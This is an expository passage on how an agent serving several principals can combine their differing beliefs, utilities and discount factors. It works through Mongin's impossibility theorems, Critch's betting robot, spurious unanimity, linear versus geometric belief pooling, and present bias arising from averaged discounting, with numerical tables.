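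To exclude such cases, Mongin's theorem for larger groups requires independence, which means that no principal's probabilities are a weighted sum of the others' and no principal's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. If only the beliefs are independent, the agent must still take its values from one person (or invert them), and if only the utilities are independent, it must take its beliefs from one person. Whether a group can meet these conditions depends on how complicated the decision is. With only two colours to disagree about, three people's beliefs can never be independent. A large board that faces a simple choice may therefore find some compromise, although, as Carol's family illustrates, it may not have the weights the board would have chosen.

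### Letting utility depend on the state

The robot that carries out the bet prefers to feed Alice when the cake is red and Bob when it is green. A utility function can represent this preference, but only if it depends on the colour. Such state-dependent utility is ordinary. For example, an umbrella is worth more in the rain, and insurance economists have to allow for the possibility that money is worth less to a person who has died.

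Mongin shows that if the agent's utility may vary freely from state to state, any positive weights produce an agent that satisfies every Pareto condition. This agent still maximises an expected value and obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, breaking only the requirement that its tastes stay the same in every state.

The agent's beliefs, however, then lose their meaning. Here are two descriptions of the robot that gives Alice and Bob equal weights:

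| Probability of red | Utility if red | Utility if green |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9A + 0.1B | 0.1A + 0.9B |
| 80% | 0.5625A + 0.0625B | 0.25A + 2.25B |

Both value the bet at 27 and the split at 20, and they agree on every other policy too. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work, because one can adjust the utilities to compensate. Mongin therefore considers this way of avoiding the paradox too easy. In his view, it works only because the theory leaves probabilities undetermined, and a theory that does so has lost most of what made it Bayesian.

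In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind suggested a way to determine the probabilities. The method is to ask people what they would choose now and what they would choose if the probabilities were some given figures. The second set of answers reveals how much they value each outcome in each state. Given those values, the first set reveals their actual beliefs.

When Mongin applies the Pareto conditions to both sets of answers, much of the paradox returns. If the chance of red were 50%, Alice and Bob would both choose the split. The betting robot would still bet, because it favours Alice after a red cake whatever probability it gives red. So it respects the preferences its principals share but violates those they would share at even odds. To respect both, the agent must take its beliefs from one principal, at least about the states in which the principals' utilities are independent.

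Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, likewise found that two people can reach a compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even when their state-dependent utilities can be identified. In Mongin's version of the two-person result, which uses his strict Pareto condition, for each state Alice and Bob must either agree on its probability or have the same preferences in it. For example, two people planning a holiday might want different things in fine weather but both prefer the museum to a walk if it rains. They can disagree about whether it will drizzle or pour, and the agent can average those beliefs, but they have to agree on the chance of fine weather.

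But it isn't obvious that the agent should respect the hypothetical preferences. Mongin grants that people may find it meaningless to ask what they would prefer if they held different beliefs. Critch's standard requires the robot to respect only the preferences that follow from the beliefs Alice and Bob actually hold.

### The hidden coin as a state

The POMDP mixture in Critch's proof, where a hidden coin decides whose utility counts, has a state-dependent utility function of this kind. With equal weights, the imaginary person who faces the mixture has these beliefs and values:

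| Coin | Colour | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Red | 0.45 | A |
| Alice | Green | 0.05 | A |
| Bob | Red | 0.05 | B |
| Bob | Green | 0.45 | B |

This is a single prior and a single utility function. The bet is worth 0.45 × 30 + 0.45 × 30 = 27, and the split is worth 20 in every row. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because the utility of an outcome depends on the coin.

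The probability of red in this table is 0.45 + 0.05 = 50%, the same as the averaged agent's at the start of this section. The two agents differ because the averaged one treats the cake's colour as independent of whose utility counts, but in the mixture they are strongly correlated. If the cake is red, there is a 90% chance that the coin picked Alice, so the expected utility is 0.9A + 0.1B, as in the first row of the earlier table.

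The coin corresponds to nothing in the world, and neither Alice nor Bob believes that it exists. Rain is a state that people can observe, insure against and bet on, but no contract can pay out on the coin because nobody will ever find out how it fell. The coin's probabilities are Pareto weights, which depend on the units of utility.

Suppose a designer multiplies Bob's utilities by ten and cuts his relative weight to a tenth to keep the robot's behaviour the same. The weights become 10/11 and 1/11, and the mixture's probability of red rises from 50% to (10 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1)/11, or about 83%, although only the units have changed. The single prior is therefore useful for calculating what the robot should do, but it would be a mistake to read it as the group's forecast of the colour.

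### Syndicates that can act as one person

In one class of cases, a group whose members have different beliefs can use one set of probabilities and one utility function for its joint decisions. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), Robert Wilson studied groups that choose a risky venture together and divide the proceeds. A surrogate is one utility function and one set of probabilities that the group can use to evaluate the total payoff, while a contract between the members sets how they divide it.

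The impossibility theorem required the agent to rank every outcome, including who gets what, whereas a surrogate ranks only the totals. The members still bet with each other where they disagree, but through the contract.

*The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1989) explains when one set of beliefs and values can stand for a group whose members hold the same beliefs. Each member's risk tolerance, a measure of willingness to take financial risks, must change linearly with wealth, and the slope must be the same for everyone. This condition holds if each member's tolerance is constant, or if everyone has logarithmic utility. The efficient contract then gives each member a fixed proportion of every gain or loss, after some fixed side payments. The group can also decide which ventures to accept before settling who gets how much.

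When beliefs differ, the group can decide on ventures without settling the weights only if every member's risk tolerance is constant. Member *j* then has utility −e^(−*c*/*tⱼ*) from a share *c*, where *tⱼ* is the risk tolerance in dollars. An efficient division makes

w*ⱼ* *pⱼ*(*s*) *uⱼ*′(*cⱼ*)

equal for every member in each state *s*, as in Blume and Easley's markets. Solving this for two members with a total payoff *x* and total risk tolerance *T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ shows that the common value is proportional to

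*p*₁(*s*)^(*t*₁/*T*) *p*₂(*s*)^(*t*₂/*T*) e^(−*x*/*T*).

Apart from a constant factor, this is what one more dollar would be worth to a single person with risk tolerance *T*. That person's probabilities come from geometric pooling, which takes a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities and rescales it to sum to one. Each member's weight is proportional to their risk tolerance. The Pareto weights affect only the constant factor, so they don't affect the choice between ventures.

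Suppose the two siblings care only about money and each has a risk tolerance of $10,000, so each would barely accept an even chance of winning $10,000 or losing about $4,900. One gives house prices an 80% chance of rising next quarter and the other gives them 40%. Their surrogate has a risk tolerance of $20,000. The geometric averages of their probabilities are √(0.8 × 0.4) = 0.566 for a rise and √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346 for a fall. Rescaled to sum to 1, these give the surrogate's probability of a rise, 62%.

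Apart from fixed side payments, the efficient contract splits the proceeds of any venture equally and adds a bet. The second sibling pays the first $3,466 if prices rise, and the first pays the second $5,493 if they fall. Given their own beliefs, each sibling would value this bet the same as a guaranteed $920.

Suppose the siblings are offered a venture that would gain $12,000 if prices rise and lose $10,000 if they fall. The surrogate values it at about $680. If the siblings accept it, each values their half of the venture together with the bet at about $1,260, which is $340 more than the bet alone. Their combined gain is exactly the surrogate's $680, so they could have left the decision to a manager who knew only the 62% and the $20,000.

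With logarithmic utility, there is still a surrogate for any given Pareto weights, found by linear pooling, but its probabilities depend on the weights when beliefs differ. The surrogate gives a price rise a 70% chance if the first sibling has three quarters of the weight, and a 50% chance if the second does. Suppose the siblings' joint wealth is $100,000 and a venture would gain $10,000 if prices rise and lose $12,000 if they fall. The first surrogate would accept the venture and the second would reject it, so the siblings have to agree on their weights before a manager can decide on the venture.

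Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that groups with different beliefs run into this kind of trouble from almost every starting position unless all their members have constant risk tolerance. These groups will even accept a gamble between two ventures when they would reject either venture on its own, which a single person who maximises expected utility would never do. Pratt and Zeckhauser compare this to a couple in which one wants to play tennis in the Bahamas and the other wants to shop in Paris. Each would rather stay at home than go on the other's holiday, but both might agree to toss a coin for it.

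Wilson had concluded that, when beliefs differ, a group can act as one person only if each member's share rises in a straight line with the total payoff in every state. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* that, at given weights, such linear contracts are sufficient for a surrogate but not necessary. With three or more members, a curve in one person's share can offset the curves in the others', much as Carol's weight offset the shifts between her children. Linear contracts become necessary if the group has to work as a syndicate whatever its members believe.

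Whether a syndicate works also depends on what its members are sharing. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume that each member cares only about their own money, and that no one can influence the outcome of the venture. The same facts must become public whatever the group decides, so that the side bets can be settled, and the members must agree on those bets before any results come in. The siblings could meet these conditions if they owned a portfolio of shares, but not with the house as long as one of them wants to live in it.

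## Should an agent honour agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs?

Members of a syndicate can settle their bets by contract and leave the joint decision to a manager, but a robot that has to divide a cake can't separate the bet from the decision. It must either carry out Alice and Bob's bet on the cake's colour or halve the cake, which both of them like less. Critch's rule makes it carry out the bet. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) argues that a planner has no duty to follow spurious unanimity, in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it.

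### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor country with old traditions and its fast-growing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for it, so cost doesn't matter. Some of the people expect the bridge to end their old way of life, and would welcome that. The rest treasure the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring a few more conveniences without threatening it. Everyone wants the bridge, but the two groups can't both be right about what it will do.

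The algebra is simple. Suppose one policy produces outcome *c* if event *E* happens and outcome *d* if it doesn't, while another policy does the reverse. Someone with probabilities P and utilities U gains this much from having the first policy instead of the second:

[P(*E*) − P(not *E*)] × [U(*c*) − U(*d*)].

If both brackets are positive for Alice and both are negative for Bob, the product is positive for each of them. In the cake example, *E* is the event that the cake is red, *c* gives Alice the whole cake and *d* gives it to Bob. Alice's gain is 0.8 × 30 = 24, and Bob's is (−0.8) × (−30) = 24.

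Even a mild disagreement can produce such cases. Suppose Alice is 80% sure of red and Bob is 70% sure, so both think red more likely than not. Both also expect a spinner to land on blue two times in three. Alice then gives "red cake and blue spinner" a 53% chance and Bob gives it 47%, so they can agree for opposite reasons on who should get the cake if that happens. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, any difference in belief leads to infinitely many spurious agreements, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order.

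Blume and colleagues imagine a town with *N* equal groups, each sure that the future will turn out in its favour. A project would benefit only the group that proves right and harm all the others. Everyone supports the project, although everyone knows it will leave only one resident in *N* better off.

Mongin argues against deferring to such agreement on the grounds that a planner needs a reason to rank one option above another. A bare preference is not enough, because it might reflect a passing taste or overlook something important. If the planner may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, and those reasons conflict, the planner has no basis for ranking the options. Choosing between the reasons would require a further principle, which the Pareto principle doesn't supply. So the planner is not obliged either to build the bridge or to refuse to build it.

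Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and put up with the second, while sentimentalists do the reverse. Mongin thinks their agreement should not bind the planner either. This goes too far for an agent with principals to serve, because nobody is mistaken about the bridge and both groups get what they expect. The cake bet is different because Alice and Bob each expect 27 from a policy that never produces more than 30 between them.

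### The case for honouring it

Mongin's argument concerns a planner who judges what is best for society. He distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the idea that a people's decisions are legitimate because they come from the people. He thinks spurious unanimity is probably a problem for that idea too, but not one serious enough to call it into question. A robot that Alice and Bob have commissioned is arguably closer to an official who carries out a decision than to a planner who evaluates one. Critch and Russell also assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree, so neither is exploiting a secret. If the robot refuses to bet, it replaces their judgement with its own.

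The principals may also stop using an agent that refuses to carry out their bet. They may have alternatives that are better than an equal split but worse than the bet, as with the small cakes worth 22. Critch's worry about states racing to build separate AI systems has the same structure.

Another defence is that an outsider may not be able to tell whether agreement is spurious. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report that the economists Darrell Duffie and Yves Sprumont reject attempts to combine beliefs and values separately, partly because of the problem that arose with the betting robot. If utility can depend on the state, a person's choices don't reveal her beliefs apart from her values. Alice, for instance, would make the same choices if she thought red and green equally likely but enjoyed cake nine times as much when it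 was red. If that were true of her, and Bob felt the same way about green, giving her the red cakes and him the green ones would be a sensible division and not a bet.

This is a serious problem for an economist who has only market data. It matters less for a robot whose owners can tell it what they believe and want, and Critch's rule requires that information anyway. Sprumont keeps the full Pareto principle, and his group no longer maximises expected utility, as we would expect from the impossibility theorems.

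Blume and colleagues take the opposing view that beliefs deserve less deference than tastes. Someone who bets on the wrong probabilities would choose differently if they knew the right ones, whereas a preference for apples over oranges involves no such mistake.

### Respecting agreement only where beliefs match

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004). Their agent must follow a shared preference only if the principals assign the same probabilities to every event the options depend on. If Alice and Bob both prefer half a cake to none, the robot must respect that, but it may ignore their shared preference for a bet on the colour.

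They proved that an agent with one belief and one utility function can meet this condition only if its utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. The averaged robot failed the full Pareto principle but satisfies this weaker version.

The proof relies on having enough events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. Two siblings who disagree about next year's house price might still agree that its last digit is as likely to be odd as even. In the published version of their paper, Pivato and Tchouante (2024) use a theorem of Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier to guarantee such events. Suppose each member of a finite group can divide the possibilities into pieces as unlikely as one likes. Then, for any list of probabilities that sum to one, the possibilities can be divided so that every member gives the pieces exactly those probabilities.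 Because everyone agrees on these probabilities, as they would for the slots of a roulette wheel, Harsanyi's theorem applies to bets on the pieces and implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities. The condition also makes the agent accept any probability that all the principals share. A similar convexity argument then shows that the agent's belief is a weighted average of the principals' beliefs.

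Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler illustrated the problem with a duel, which Dietrich (2021) retells with his own numbers in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*. A cautious gentleman and a reckless one are deciding whether to fight. Each gets utility 1 from winning and 0 from not fighting. Losing has utility −5 for the cautious man and 0 for the reckless man, who doesn't mind dying. The cautious man will win if he is stronger, and lose if the reckless man is stronger or has a better weapon.

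| | Cautious man is stronger | Reckless man is stronger | Reckless man has a better weapon | Expected utility of a duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious man's beliefs | 85% | 5% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Reckless man's beliefs | 15% | 15% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 10% | 40% | −0.75 |

Both men want to fight, because each is 85% sure that he will win. The last row describes an agent that averages their beliefs and their utilities. It assigns a utility of 0.5 to a victory for the cautious man and −2 to a victory for the reckless man, so it favours a duel only if the cautious man's chance of winning is above 80%. It puts that chance at 50%, so it forbids the duel.

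### Agreement on probabilities can be spurious too

The weaker condition still relies on agreed probabilities, and people can agree on a probability for bad reasons. Mongin had already described such a case in 1997. Suppose 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An agent that has seen neither ball asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even.

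Suppose both people drew white. Each thinks the number is even only if the other also drew white, so both answer 10%. Their average is also 10%, and the condition requires the agent to accept that figure. But anyone who drew black would have answered 90%, so the agent can infer that both balls are white and the number is certainly even.

Pivato and Tchouante give an example in which the agent also has private information. The agent and both principals each end up 75% sure of the same event, although the combined evidence of any two of them would rule it out. Mongin and Pivato named this problem complementary ignorance in 2020.

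In the urn example, the two can solve the problem by telling each other their figures. Each can then infer what the other drew, and both move to 100%. Critch and Russell's principals already know each other's beliefs, so they wouldn't stay in this position.

Discussion may not help when people share a conclusion but dispute each other's reasons for it. Dietrich imagines people who all believe that Brexit will harm the British economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers predicted harm and were right. Others think the advisers predicted no harm and were wrong. Suppose one person is 90% sure that the advisers predicted harm and 90% sure that they were right, and treats these as independent questions. This person's probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Another person, who is 90% sure of the opposite answer to each question, also arrives at 82%. An agent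 that averages their probabilities of harm adopts 82% too, although the two people disagree about both of the facts behind it.

### Pooling before or after the news

Dietrich also objects that an agent that averages beliefs may not learn properly. Suppose the two gentlemen and their agent find out that the reckless man does not have a better weapon. By Bayes' rule, the cautious man raises his probability of winning from 85% to 0.85/0.9, or 94.4%. The reckless man now gives each of them a 50% chance of winning.

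| Method | Cautious man's chance of winning | Agent's expected utility of a duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average the beliefs, then update | 83.3% | 0.08 |
| Update, then average with equal weights | 72.2% | −0.19 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 80.5% | 0.01 |
| Update, then average with likelihood-adjusted weights | 83.3% | 0.08 |

After the news, an agent that averages the two men's beliefs first and then updates the average allows the duel. An agent that asks the men for their new beliefs and averages those with equal weights forbids it. The order of the steps changes the decision, even though the evidence and the people are the same. Dietrich warns that this dependence on order leaves the group unable to carry out stable plans and lets someone influence its choices by delaying information.

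Geometric pooling gives the same answer whether the agent pools before or after the news. Before the news, the geometric averages are √(0.85 × 0.15) = 0.357 for the cautious man being stronger and √(0.05 × 0.15) = 0.087 for the reckless man being stronger. The news rules out the third possibility, so the agent rescales these two figures to sum to 1, which gives 0.357/(0.357 + 0.087) = 80.5% for the cautious man. If each man updates first, he divides his probabilities for the two remaining states by the same number. That number cancels when the agent rescales, so the answer is again 80.5%.

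Linear pooling also passes this test if its weights change with the evidence. The cautious man had given the news a 90% chance, and the reckless man had given it 30%. Multiplying their equal weights by these likelihoods and rescaling gives 75% and 25%. With these weights, the average of their updated probabilities is 0.75 × 94.4% + 0.25 × 50% = 83.3%, the same result the agent gets by pooling first and then updating.

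This works for any starting weights because it is Bayes' rule applied to the pooled prior. The likelihoods are the same as in Critch's formula, but in linear pooling they change only how much each principal influences the agent's beliefs. The weights on utilities stay fixed, whereas under Critch's rule a principal who predicts well gains influence over whose wishes the agent serves.

Dietrich points out that letting the weights depend on people's current beliefs does not fix linear pooling, unless one person gets all the weight. Likelihood-adjusted weights avoid this result because they also depend on past beliefs. Suppose the two men's current beliefs are again 94.4% and 50%, but this time the cautious man had given the news a 30% chance and the reckless man had given it 90%. The weights would then be 25% and 75%, and the average would be 61.1%. An agent that looks only at current beliefs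 can't tell this case from the original one.

This objection is therefore not a serious problem for a robot with a full memory, which can average its principals' beliefs once, when they commission it, and then update on its own. It is more serious for a board that polls its members at every meeting. Timing is still a problem for the robot, since principals who commission it just after some public news will get a different agent than if they had commissioned it just before, unless they adjust the starting weights.

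### Why only geometric pooling passes Dietrich's test

Dietrich requires an agent to respect shared preferences only when the principals agree on every probability. Neither the bet on the cake nor the Brexit example meets this condition. He also requires that when everyone learns the same fact, the agent's new preferences be its old ones updated by Bayes' rule, and that its preferences depend continuously on the principals'. He proves that, if there are at least three possible states, the only agents that satisfy these requirements combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average.

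To see why beliefs must combine geometrically, suppose everyone learns that one of two states is true. The principals' odds between those two states don't change, and the agent's must not change either. So the agent's odds between any two states can depend only on the principals' odds between those two.

Odds also multiply. If state 1 is twice as likely as state 2, and state 2 is three times as likely as state 3, then state 1 is six times as likely as state 3. The agent's odds must multiply in the same way, and the only continuous formula that does this raises each principal's odds to a fixed power and multiplies the results. The powers must sum to one, or the agent would change a belief that all its principals share. With only two states, such as a red or a green cake, learning which one is true leaves no odds to update, and Dietrich's conditions also allow averaging.

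The agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities because Harsanyi's theorem applies whenever the principals share all their beliefs. Learning changes beliefs but not values, so the same weighted sum must apply when their beliefs differ. If the principals' values change, the weights may change too, but they can't depend on anyone's beliefs.

In the Brexit example, the advisers either predicted harm or didn't, and they are either right or wrong, which makes four combinations. Geometric pooling gives each combination a probability of 25%, so the probability of harm falls from the agreed 82% to 50%. This seems to better reflect the views of two people who contradict each other on both questions.

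Geometric pooling also handles the urn correctly if the agent asks for each person's probabilities for all four combinations of balls. Each person gives zero probability to any combination in which their own ball is black, so only the combination of two white balls remains. Dietrich shows that as long as everyone's beliefs have positive weight, the geometric rule stays consistent with Bayes' rule even when only one person learns something. If only the cautious man had learned that his opponent had no better weapon, a geometric agent would rule out that weapon. An agent that averages the two men's new beliefs with equal weights would still give it a 35% chance.

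But these successes depend on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. Geometric pooling gives the mistaken 10% if the agent considers only whether the number of white balls is even or odd, and 82% if the agent considers only whether Brexit will do harm. Linear pooling gives the same answer at any level of detail. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational agent would always use the finest possible description. He adds that people who start thinking about finer possibilities tend to revise their old beliefs, so in practice linear pooling isn't stable either.

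Geometric pooling also lets any principal veto a possibility by giving it zero probability. In the FrozenLake experiment, one principal was certain that the agent would never slip. An agent that used geometric pooling and gave this principal's beliefs any weight would also have ruled out slipping, and could not have updated when it slipped on its first move. Dietrich assumes that there is always at least one state that nobody rules out, because no one can have conclusive evidence against the truth. That is reasonable for people who rule out only what they know to be false, but the FrozenLake principal ruled out something that happened.

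### Settling the values and leaving the beliefs open

Pivato and Tchouante treat the agent's utility function as an ethical matter and its belief as a matter of evidence. They see no reason why one theorem should determine both, so they look for a condition that determines only the utility function.

Their condition uses events that nearly everyone must agree about. Suppose two people disagree about some number between 0 and 1, but neither has beliefs with sudden jumps. They may disagree about its first decimal digit, but both will give each possible value of the twentieth digit a probability very close to 10%. Now compare two series of bets on later and later digits. If all the principals end up preferring one series to the other, the agent must not end up with the opposite preference.

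Assume also that everyone agrees on how to rank at least one pair of lotteries over outcomes. Pivato and Tchouante prove that an expected-utility agent with suitably smooth beliefs satisfies the condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities with no negative weights. The condition doesn't otherwise limit the agent's beliefs. It is also robust to complementary ignorance, because new information changes people's beliefs about the early digits but not, in the limit, about the late ones.

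Under this approach, a robot with the bakery's records can use them to decide whether to halve the cake. Economists of the *ex post* school, such as Peter Hammond, had earlier reached a similar position by applying the Pareto principle only to the outcomes known once the uncertainty is resolved. Mongin objected that these economists never explain where the agent's belief should come from.

Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for beliefs, which concerns bets between two outcomes that everyone, including the agent, ranks the same way. If all the principals prefer one such bet to another, the agent must too. For principals who maximise expected utility, this makes the agent's belief a weighted average of theirs. But it also makes the agent follow any agreement about which of two events is more likely, and Mongin's urn shows why that can be a mistake. A designer may therefore want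 to adopt Pivato and Tchouante's condition for utilities without the one for beliefs.

A deeper objection, which Mongin credits to John Broome and others, is that no outcome is really final. Living in the inherited house is an outcome in the siblings' decision, but how good it turns out to be depends on the neighbours, the roof and much else. So each sibling's utility for the house depends on beliefs about these things, and two siblings who both value it highly may do so for contradictory reasons. An agent that tries to ignore their beliefs by adding up only their utilities can therefore still rely on contradictory beliefs.

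The rules differ in which properties they keep:

| Rule | Follows shared preferences beforehand | Updates by Bayes' rule | Has one belief and one utility function | Resists spurious agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's rule | Always | Yes | Only if utility may depend on the hidden coin | No |
| Summed utilities, beliefs averaged afresh with fixed weights | If the principals agree on the relevant probabilities | No | Yes, at any one time | Not if the agreed probabilities are themselves spurious |
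| Summed utilities, beliefs averaged with likelihood-adjusted weights | If the principals agree on the relevant probabilities | Yes | Yes | Not if the agreed probabilities are themselves spurious |
| Summed utilities, geometric beliefs | Guaranteed only if the principals agree on all probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the list of states is detailed enough |
| Summed utilities, agent's own belief | Guaranteed only for bets on nearly objective chances | Yes, if the agent updates its own prior | Yes | Yes, unless the agent takes its belief from a spurious consensus |

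### Judging one bet at a time

Some economists test each proposed trade instead of giving the group a belief of its own. Under the No-Betting Pareto test of Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), a trade is approved if everyone involved prefers it and there is some single belief under which they would all gain, even if none of them holds that belief. Replacing an equal split with the cake bet fails this test, because two people who share a belief can't both prefer the bet.

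Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, argues that this test is too permissive, using the example of a bet on the filling of a pillow. Alice and Bob agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, in which case they will resell the pillow and each make $30. The only other possibilities are feathers and polyester. If the filling is feathers, Alice loses $100 and Bob gains $10. If it is polyester, Alice gains $10 and Bob loses $100. Alice gives polyester an 80% chance and Bob gives feathers an 80% chance, so each expects to gain $1.

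If both thought goose down had a 70% chance, feathers 20% and polyester 10%, Alice would expect to gain $2 and Bob $13. The bet therefore passes No-Betting Pareto. But both actually believe the chance of goose down is only 10%. Qu requires the hypothetical belief to match every probability on which the traders already agree, and the bet fails this stricter test.

Qu also proves that, to show such a failure, it is enough to find one way of weighting the traders under which their total gain is never positive, however the disputed questions turn out. With equal weights, the total gain from the pillow bet averages 0.1 × $60 − 0.9 × $90 = −$75, whether the ordinary pillows contain feathers or polyester.

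Neither test blocks every dubious agreement, and both would allow Dietrich's duel. If the two gentlemen shared a belief that the cautious man had a 90% chance of winning, a duel would be worth 0.4 to him and 0.1 to the reckless man, who has nothing to lose. Qu's stricter test doesn't exclude this belief, because the two men don't agree on any event of intermediate probability.

The tests also leave some choices unsettled. A move from halving the cake to betting on it fails them, but so does a move from betting to halving, because Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. Blume and colleagues note that No-Betting Pareto can also be intransitive, so a move from one policy to a second may pass, as may a move from the second to a third, even though a move directly from the first to the third fails.

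A proposal by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong can settle the choice between betting and halving if the designer fixes weights on the principals' utilities. The designer then compares the weighted totals under every mixture of the principals' beliefs. With equal weights, halving the cake scores higher than betting under all of them. With a weight of 0.8 on Alice, halving does not always score higher. If red has a 90% chance, for example, the bet scores 22.2 and halving scores 20.

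Betting passes the tests more easily when the alternative is a harmful race. In the earlier example, Alice and Bob both preferred the betting robot to a race for the cake. They would still prefer it if they both adopted the average of their beliefs, which puts the colour and the race at even odds. Averaging preserves any probability on which they agree, so the move from racing to the betting robot passes Qu's test as well as No-Betting Pareto. An agent could therefore refuse to bet when its principals would otherwise accept an equal split, and agree to bet when they would otherwise race.

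## Why does serving principals with different patience make an agent inconsistent over time?

Suppose from here on that Alice and Bob agree on all the facts. They no longer want to bet on the colour of a cake, and by Harsanyi's theorem an agent can add up their utilities with fixed weights. But if one of them is more patient than the other, an agent that reapplies those weights each day may keep abandoning its own plans, even though neither Alice nor Bob would abandon theirs.

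### How averaging creates a bias toward the present

A discount factor is the number by which someone multiplies the value of a reward for each period of delay. Say that Alice's is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.9, that they enjoy the same household treats equally, and that their robot gives them equal weights. A treat that arrives after *t* periods then counts for 0.5ᵗ with Alice and 0.9ᵗ with Bob, and the robot uses the average. Its own discount factor between one period and the next depends on how far away those periods are:

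| Periods compared | Alice | Bob | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now and 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 10 and 11 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The robot's discount factor between periods *t* and *t* + 1 is an average of 0.5 and 0.9, weighted by 0.5ᵗ and 0.9ᵗ. Alice values a reward ten periods away at about 0.001 of its full value, compared with 0.35 for Bob, so her impatience hardly affects how the robot ranks distant rewards.

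Suppose the robot must choose between a treat worth 10 and one worth 13 that comes a period later. Alice would always take the 10, and Bob would always wait for the 13. If the first treat is available now, the robot values the second at 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 and takes the 10. If the choice is ten periods away, it values waiting at about 0.9 × 13 = 11.7, so it plans to wait, but when the tenth period arrives, it takes the 10 instead.

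This inconsistency can hurt both Alice and Bob. Suppose the household has a claim to the 10 in period 10, and a dealer will exchange it for the 13 in period 11, or reverse the exchange, for a small fee each time. The robot pays to make the exchange today and pays again in period 10 to reverse it. Alice and Bob end up with the treat they started with, but they have lost two fees.

Jackson and Yariv (2011) proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that if people have the same utility function but different discount factors, any weighted sum of their utilities that gives positive weight to at least two different factors is present-biased. Delaying two rewards equally can then turn a preference for the earlier one into a preference for the later one, but never the reverse. In a large population with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum multiplies a reward after *t* periods by 1/(1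 + *t*). This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to model impulsive individuals. So an economist who estimates the preferences of an average consumer may find a present bias that no actual consumer has.

### The procrastinator

Pitis gives an example in which the agent never carries out its plan. Each day, it can either work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Pitis describes these as two goals of one agent, but they could also belong to two principals, with Alice caring only about play and Bob only about work.

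| Plan | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing today instead of working gains 0.5 and loses 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow would gain only 0.25 and lose 0.27. The agent therefore decides to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if it recalculates tomorrow, the gain and loss are again 0.5 and 0.3, so it plays again instead of working as planned.

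The agent ends up playing every day, which has the lowest total of the four plans, though working once and then always playing would be lower still, at 0.80. Always playing is also the best plan for Alice and gives Bob nothing, although the agent was supposed to weigh them equally. Anticipating its later choices wouldn't help the agent, because playing today adds 0.5 and working adds 0.3 regardless of what it expects to do on later days.

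The example also shows a limit of Markovian rewards, the usual way of specifying a goal in reinforcement learning. A Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action. With such a reward and a single discount factor, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The procrastinator's state never changes, so such a policy does the same thing every day. Playing once and then working therefore cannot be better than both always playing and always working under any Markovian reward.

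### Why a single discount factor doesn't help

The robot could avoid changing its mind by discounting everything at a constant 0.7. It would then reject some plans that both Alice and Bob prefer. Suppose the household receives a steady allowance, and the robot can arrange for 48 more now, 140 less next period and 100 more the period after. If everyone's utility is proportional to money, the change is worth

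Alice: 48 − 0.5 × 140 + 0.25 × 100 = 3

Bob: 48 − 0.9 × 140 + 0.81 × 100 = 3

Robot: 48 − 0.7 × 140 + 0.49 × 100 = −1

Alice likes getting more money now, and Bob likes getting more in total. The robot turns the change down.

At any discount factor δ, the change is worth 100(δ − 0.6)(δ − 0.8), which is negative only between 0.6 and 0.8. If the robot uses a constant discount factor that no principal has, one can design a similar change whose negative range contains the robot's factor and no principal's. Jackson and Yariv use such a construction, with three periods, to prove that a consistent agent that respects unanimous preferences must copy one principal's discount factor. A longer construction shows that the agent must also copy that principal's tastes if no other principal has the same discount factor.

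*Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of the paper, concludes that whenever people differ in patience, every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent. "Efficient" here means only that the agent follows preferences that everyone shares. The working paper also assumes that everyone has the same consumption stream and that utilities are smooth. The conflict requires more than two periods. With only two, an agent that used the average discount factor would always follow unanimous preferences, at least if everyone had the same utility function.

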